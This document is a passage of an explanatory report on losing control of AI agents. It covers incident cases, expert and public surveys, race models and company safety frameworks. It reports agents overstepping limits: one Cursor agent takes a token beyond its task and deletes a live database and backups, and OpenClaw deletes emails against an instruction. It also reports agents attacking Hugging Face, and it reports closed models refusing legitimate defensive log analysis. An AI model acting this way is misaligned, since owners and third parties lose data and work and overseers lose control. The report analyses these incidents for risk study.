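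The share of OpenAI's agents that joined the breach of Hugging Face depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000, then between 0.7% and 3.5% of them joined the attack. The share was about 58% among those that found the message board, and more than 90% among those that had been using it for some time beforehand. None of these figures is the definitive rate at which OpenAI's agents attack strangers. The agents also influenced each other, so the actions of the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

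The reports also make a trend hard to identify. Most date from the months after 21 July, when the companies had begun to search for incidents, but some of the incidents they describe happened in April, May and June. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more searching, more capable agents or both.

Incident counts are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI searched billions of runs and Anthropic hundreds of millions of transcripts, with different tools and different ideas of what to report. A company that searched nothing would have no incidents to report. To estimate how often incidents happen, somebody would have to define an incident in advance, count the runs in which one was possible, and check a random sample with a method whose error rate is known. An outside body would have to do the checking, or at least choose the sample, because the company decides what to publish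 and has a financial interest in the result.

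## Programs that escaped individuals and ordinary businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their incidents by searching their own records. Small firms and private individuals rarely keep such records, so the evidence about them comes from court files, regulators' orders and owners who chose to publicise an accident. Two well-documented cases, from 1988 and 2012, involved ordinary software that followed fixed rules, and two from 2026 involved AI agents of a kind that anyone can install.

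### A student's worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in his criminal case, he wanted to show how poorly computer networks were secured. The worm got into each new machine on its own, by guessing passwords or using flaws Morris had discovered in common programs. He meant it to use little computing time and leave only one copy on each machine, so that nobody would notice it.

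To avoid putting more than one copy on a computer, the worm checked for an existing copy and moved on if the computer reported one. Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He expected the extra copies to do little harm because people shut their computers down every week or two, which would end the copies running on them. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Seven checks between shutdowns would add one extra copy, while 700 would add about 100, and each of those would go on to check other computers.

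Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. By the next morning it had reached research centres across the United States, and many machines slowed to a halt or crashed. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. Network congestion delayed the message until it was too late. The worm was also hard to stop because Morris had deliberately made it difficult to detect and kill.

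The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet at the time. According to a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, that figure apparently came from applying an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines (GAO 1989). A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 computers and the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, so the cost was mostly staff time at the universities, laboratories and military sites that had to clean up. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it erase files.

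A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that he had never meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission. This reasoning covers a person who releases a worm on purpose, but it would be harder to apply to an owner whose agent breaks into a stranger's system during an ordinary errand, because the court also noted that Congress had worded the act to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

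During the outbreak, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the Internet, which also cut them off from news of the fix. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Internet's first network, responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It did so on 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing journal. CERT had a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call, but GAO noted that it had no authority and could only make recommendations.

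### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It delegated the last step of a trade to a router, a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without a person approving each one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reconstructed what went wrong and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

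The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped once it had filled an order.

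While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had received warnings. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them when they arrived. An earlier warning came in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using test data following a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

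Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that held trades its systems could not match to an order, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. When the market opened, senior staff saw the account filling up on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the router would have stopped it from buying more shares, though Knight would still have held those it had already bought.

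Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), the shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Other firms bailed Knight out, including its rival Getco, which merged with it the following year. The mistaken trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some people trading those stocks that morning got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one.

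In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. This was about 2.6% of what the accident had already cost it. The SEC's announcement describes the case as its first under the 2010 market access rule (SEC 2013). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit.

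### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system where programmers test changes before customers see them.

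The agent ran into a login problem. According to Crane's account, as Botcrawl relates it, the agent searched through files unrelated to its task without asking for help and found a token, a kind of digital key, for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It then used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the login problem. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and the recent backups.

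Crane had given the agent a task in staging, but nothing confined it there. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised how much the token could do. Railway's system also accepted the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* puts more of the blame on PocketOS, for using the agent on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment. Crane blamed "systemic failures". The reports agree that the most important factor was the agent's ability to get a key to the live system.

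Some of the details come from the agent's own explanation, which Crane asked for afterwards. The Verge advises treating them with skepticism. A model's account of its reasons is generated text like its other output, and may be wrong. The deletion itself is better supported, because Railway confirmed that the data had since been restored.

No human supervisor could have stopped the agent within nine seconds. PocketOS needed safeguards already in place, such as a token that worked only in staging, a backup stored elsewhere, or a delay before a deletion took effect.

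The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The car rental firms had chosen PocketOS, which had in turn chosen to use Cursor and Railway. The firms therefore lost access to their booking records because of an agent they may never have heard of. Customers who came to collect cars that weekend may also have been affected.

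### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI later tested in a sandbox, to manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

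The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When Yue connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. According to the website Accuracy, Yue said the larger inbox triggered *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She said the agent lost her instruction during this step.

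If she is right, the weeks of good behaviour were weak evidence. They did test whether the agent would wait for permission, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so they couldn't show how the agent would behave after it. Starting with something unimportant and moving on only after the agent had earned some trust is what a careful user should do, but it didn't protect her, even though she is an expert in the subject.

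Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening and used her phone to try to stop them. Willison (2026) describes her screenshots, in which the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue was meanwhile asking it what was going on. She eventually ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. She later told the agent that it had not stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host", in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

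Her messages failed because they reached the agent the same way her original instruction had, as text for the model to read and act on, so they could work only if the agent responded to them. Ending the processes on the computer did not depend on the agent. Anyone who runs an agent can find out in advance whether they have a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its response, and how far away that control is.

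The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The promise was unreliable because compaction could remove it as easily as it had removed the instruction. Only Yue clearly lost anything, and this was a very small deviation on the scale Stix and colleagues used. The same sequence of events would be more serious if the agent were managing a clinic's appointments.

### What open weights change

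When a business rents a closed model, as PocketOS did, the model usually runs on computers the developer controls or has contracts for. The developer can look for dangerous patterns in the requests, suspend a customer, or withdraw the model from everyone, as OpenAI did internally with its main model in July. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because the copies run on other people's computers. Open weights therefore remove a second party who might have stopped an agent when its operator could not or would not, though they do not make the agent harder for the operator to stop.

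That second party, Anthropic, could in principle have cut off PocketOS's agent, but not in nine seconds, and from a distance a mistaken deletion looks much like an intended one. Central control is more useful when the harm continues for days or when one fault affects thousands of users. For example, a developer might discover that its model tends to attack outside systems when a task is impossible. It could change a closed model for everybody that afternoon, but if the weights were open, it could only publish a better version and hope that people switched.

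Events around the time of the Morris worm suggest that releasing a repair does not reliably protect computers. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a repair for a flaw in a file transfer program. In November and December intruders used the same flaw to get into several sites, including the research organisation Mitre. GAO found that Mitre had installed the repair on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. Publishing a repair also helps attackers find the flaw, so users need to install the repair before attackers reach their computers.

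How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

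Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. If that lag holds, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking skills of the best closed models of July 2026.

These estimates depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It finds that public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies that may run them badly. This evidence is consistent with a lag of four to eight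 months. Even eight months gives governments and businesses little time to prepare for what the newest closed models can do.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face needed an open model during the July breach. Its staff had to work through large logs of the attack quickly, and they first tried leading models available only through their developers' services. Those services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

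Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company says that using AI for the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. A closed service, even if it had agreed to do the work, would have required Hugging Face to send it the data.

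In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that an American model went out of control and attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reports that Washington was already debating whether to restrict open-weight models, which made the timing awkward for supporters of restrictions. A US ban would not have removed the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, from the computers of people willing to break the law, but it might have kept Hugging Face from using it.

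This one case does not prove that open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face did not need permission to use it, but attackers do not need permission either. Developers could also meet much of the need by approving security teams in advance for less restricted access. That would suit a large company with a security department better than a firm the size of PocketOS, which would probably not think to apply until an attack had started. Openness therefore most benefits small operators, which are also the least equipped to supervise what they run.

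### Why rules for large developers miss these operators

Most of the new laws on AI safety apply to frontier developers, which they define by computing power, cost or revenue. None of the four owners would qualify. Morris was a student, Yue was acting as a private person, PocketOS rented its model, and Knight was a large firm but not an AI company.

It is reasonable to leave small operators out of the rules because their accidents are usually small, the people they harm can sue, and a bakery can't employ a compliance department. Rules for developers also reach small operators indirectly, because a developer that trains its model to ask before deleting anything protects every customer who rents it. But such rules would not have covered the token that PocketOS left within the agent's reach, which Anthropic did not issue, or Railway, which Anthropic doesn't run. Ordering the developer to shut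 down the model would have been too slow to help PocketOS and would have cut off every other customer. Open weights also weaken the link between a developer's size and the danger over time, since a student can download this autumn capabilities that only a few companies had in the spring.

The market access rule, by contrast, applies to whoever has the connection to the exchange, whatever the firm's size and whoever wrote its software. It requires limits that automatically block orders, a yearly review and a certificate signed by the chief executive. The rule did not prevent Knight's losses, because Knight's own staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, and the SEC's penalty came more than 14 months after the accident. But the rule required a control that Knight lacked, a financial limit connected to its orders, and Knight would probably have lost far less if it had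 complied.

An equivalent for AI agents could apply to the services that let them do damage, such as cloud hosts, payment companies and email providers. Railway, for instance, could have held a deletion for a day or asked a person to confirm it. Such checks would protect customers whatever model they ran, including an open-weight one, because even a downloaded agent needs someone's service to spend money or delete a hosted database. They would do less to stop an agent working on its owner's computer, and little to stop one that breaks in through a flaw, as Morris's worm did, because a break-in bypasses them.

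## What experts and the public believe about keeping control

Neither the tests nor the incident reports show how often people lose control of AI systems. Lawmakers who want a number have to rely on people's judgement, and researchers have collected a great deal of it. The two main surveys of experts predate the breaches of 2026.

### How the Delphi panel worked

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and they can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous colleague, and repetition clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

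The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated only the ones they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. In later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, the written comments, and summaries of those comments. AI generated at least some of the summaries.

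### Where loss of control ranked

Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks, so the ranking can't show where it would stand as a whole. The closest risk was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which Saeri and colleagues call misalignment. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer check them, fits better under "loss of human agency". An agent that hacks its way out of a sandbox might count under "dangerous capabilities".

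The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by the two most relevant to control.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
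| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Governance failure | Outside the top five | About 14% | 5 to 10% |

Governance failure means that rules and oversight do not keep pace with the technology. Saeri and colleagues give a single range of 14 to 17% for governance failure and competition together, with competition at the upper end.

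The experts thought misalignment was more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but it ranked lower on average severity. A risk that will almost certainly do moderate harm can have a higher average than one that will probably do little harm but could do a great deal. The order of the top five is also uncertain, since three tie at 3.49 and the 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

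A catastrophe in this study can be far less severe than extinction. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were better off. The 17% figure for misalignment therefore includes expensive accidents that people could eventually contain.

The experts in the study gave at least a 10% chance to each of 18 separate risks, and nobody asked them for the chance that at least one would happen. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* misreports this as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe within five years. With a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one would be about 85% if the risks were independent, or 10% if they all happened together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues think the risks are probably correlated, which would put the chance somewhere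 in between.

The panel's average for misalignment also hides wide disagreement. If half of a panel answered 1% and the other half 33%, the average would be 17%, even though no member gave an answer close to that. On this panel, some members thought the risk implausible because AI has no goals of its own. One expected models by 2030 to complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a sustained attack on infrastructure. Another replied to the sceptics that an AI system doesn't need humanlike goals to act against its user's goals, and gave the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database.

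### Who should act, and who gets hurt

The panel also rated how responsible seven groups of people and organisations were for each risk, and how vulnerable they were to it. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. "Affected stakeholders", a group close to third parties, scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. One expert explained that such people lack the leverage to reduce the risk. The panel rated AI users about as vulnerable and at most moderately responsible.

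One panellist disagreed, comparing a general-purpose model to a knife and arguing that holding the maker responsible for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Evidence alone can't settle this dispute, because it is partly about who ought to carry the burden. Saeri and colleagues also combined three ideas in one score: who should act, who is able to, and whose failure lets the harm happen. A high score for developers could therefore reflect any of the three. None of the seven categories clearly fits a company like Railway, which neither built nor ran the agent that used its service.

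Saeri and colleagues note that the same split exists in aviation, where passengers bear the risk while manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two sides in aviation, but comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the two groups the panel held most responsible could fail together, because developers under competitive pressure have a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

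### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its best-known question, as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and the outcome it describes is much worse than the catastrophe the Delphi panel considered.

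The median answer was 5% among the 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the fourth round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, during a public argument about the summer's breaches, but had collected the answers in December 2024, according to a Hungarian report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers are therefore evidence of what researchers thought 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face.

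In 2022 AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely people were to suffer extinction or disempowerment because they failed to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the 5% that others gave for extinction or disempowerment from AI of any cause. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because failed control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that a small difference between the two groups of respondents could have doubled the median, because it fell close to the divide between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. Mentioning control may also have made the danger easier to imagine. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median's rise from one to the other between 2023 and 2024 does not show that researchers became twice as worried.

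Wording affects other answers far more. In the fourth round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Grace has since argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method that people underrate its robustness because of misunderstandings.

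When researchers described their concerns in their own words, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance when asked about it and still worry most about a harm that is already happening.

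*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models answered AI Impacts' question. Their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls, so they are not independent opinions.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. Two uncertainties they describe help to explain this. The first is how capable AI will become. They consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and an expert who expects a stall has little reason to fear systems that nobody can stop. The second is how much reassurance to take from a test that finds no problem, since the model may have detected that it was being tested.

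*Superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, also tend to give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe than the Delphi panel did, such as 800 million deaths, so the gap between their estimates is smaller than it looks.

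Superforecasters are calmer, but apparently not because they expect slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The respondents were not necessarily the people in the tournaments, but the result suggests that the groups disagree about what capable systems will do as well as when they will arrive. The software forecasts can be checked as those dates pass, but forecasts of extinction are much harder to score because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

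### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People often study AI risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately recruited such specialists, some of whom volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 20% completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general.

AI Impacts invited a broader group, but received responses from only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses. In the fourth round, 51% of those who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or fewer than 4% of those invited. Those who didn't respond may have been less worried, or just too busy.

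Both surveys include few people from the companies that build the most capable systems. These people know the newest systems best, but they also have the most money at stake. Only nine members of the Delphi panel worked at such a company. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably under-represents them too, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which it draws its list.

That interest can bias them in either direction. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, as critics said of OpenAI's announcement in July. But such a warning can also invite regulation, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to sound reassuring. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down the power of what they were building. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague who works on alignment at Anthropic,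 then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Safety researchers have a professional interest too, since their work depends on others taking the risk seriously. Hubinger may still be right, but his estimate should carry weight only to the extent that he can give reasons others can check.

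Opinion seems to have hardened after the summer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, a new survey found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Without an earlier survey of similar people on the same question, neither report shows how many changed their minds.

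### What the public wants

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Both are probably majorities, since a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, though weighting usually makes the true margin somewhat larger. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so these fears evidently do not keep people from using AI.

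The 63% does not measure trust in companies, because the question was about humans in general. A person could trust OpenAI to control its models today and still expect people to lose control in fifty years, or could distrust the company and still think AI will never amount to much.

NDTV cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates stronger AI regulation, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development and 65% wanted US companies to pace development even if China did not agree to do the same. NDTV gives no date, sample size, margin or exact wording. The 83% includes both people who want a safety inspection and people who want a halt, so it does not measure support for any particular law. The 65% is more informative because it covers the case where China does not agree, which opponents of regulation often raise.

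These figures appeared in the press after the Hugging Face breach, but comparing them with YouGov's would not show whether the breach changed opinion, because the questions differ. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question before and after July. A question about binding rules would also have to specify the rule, such as requiring a company to get an outside inspector's approval before it releases a model.

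Even a well-designed public poll could not establish whether companies can keep control of their AI systems. Most respondents have never seen an agent's logs, and a majority could be wrong in either direction. Surveys of experts have the same limit, though experts know more. Their average of 17% reflects the arguments and evidence they had in 2025, and a better shutdown method could make it obsolete. The public does have authority on how much risk it is willing to bear for somebody else's product. Regulators need that answer, which engineers cannot supply, before they can set a limit.

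## Companies' own rules, and what competition does to them

Until a regulator sets a limit on risk, each developer sets its own. A developer has reasons to be careful, because it can lose customers and money after an accident. But it pays the whole cost of preventing an accident and usually bears only part of the harm if one happens.

### A safeguard that a company declines to buy

Suppose a company's agents have a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that does $2 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year, such as a monitoring team with the power to stop any run, would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $80 million a year to $20 million. The safeguard is well worth buying for society, since it prevents $60 million of expected harm a year, twice what it costs.

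The company compares the $30 million with its own share of the harm. If it would bear 20%, through lost sales, repairs and damages, the safeguard would save it only $12 million a year, so it declines. It buys the safeguard only if it would bear at least half of the harm.

Competition can raise that share. If the safeguard also delays releases and rivals take $20 million of sales as a result, it costs the company $50 million and is worth buying only if the company bears at least five-sixths of the harm. Most of the lost sales are no loss to society, because the customers get a similar product from a rival. If every company accepted the same delay, none would lose those sales to the others. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule that applies to everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

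The company also relies on its own estimate of the risk. If its staff believe the safeguard would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.25%, they would estimate the benefit to society at only $15 million and decline the safeguard even if the company bore all the harm.

Companies have good commercial reasons to develop some kinds of control. Few customers will keep paying for an agent that ignores their instructions, so the bakery's owner can expect developers to work on making agents follow them. But no developer gains a sale by protecting the mill that hired a night shift, because the mill is not a customer. Companies can also be careless about losses they bear themselves. Knight Capital's shareholders bore most of the cost of its 45 minutes of bad trades, yet the firm had never connected its financial limit to anything that could block an order.

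### A race in which caution costs speed

The example treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that respond to one another as they compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 0.3.

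A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below 0.2, which makes winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up does not try to overtake. If the leader chose a level above 0.4, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1.

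When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), again capped at 1. The table applies both rules to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
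| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when cutting precautions does more than skill to help a team win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the danger. Two teams that know they are nearly level have the most reason to cut corners.

These percentages are not forecasts. Real companies share a market, and one that finishes second can still sell its product. Some precautions take almost no time, such as checking before a test that the internet connection is off. The model also assumes that nobody can make binding agreements or learn from a small accident, whereas this summer's breaches gave both companies a chance to learn. The finding about information concerns capability, so it is not an argument against letting rivals inspect one another's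 safeguards, which might make an agreement possible. The model's prediction that a developer will be more careful when it has a comfortable lead than when rivals are close does apply to real companies.

### From Asilomar to company frameworks

Researchers and company leaders were already worried about a race in January 2017, when they met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Another was that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and a third was that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. The principles included no tests or deadlines, and nobody was given the job of judging whether signatories had kept them.

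The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul, were more specific. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Each promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This is the strongest kind of promise about control, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

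The published frameworks differ in what they promise about control:

- **Anthropic** published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.
- **OpenAI**'s Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and during development at the "Critical" level. It listed self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without thresholds. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly.
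- **Google DeepMind**'s Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. These are nearly the same three abilities as in the EU's Code. It relies at first on automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out.

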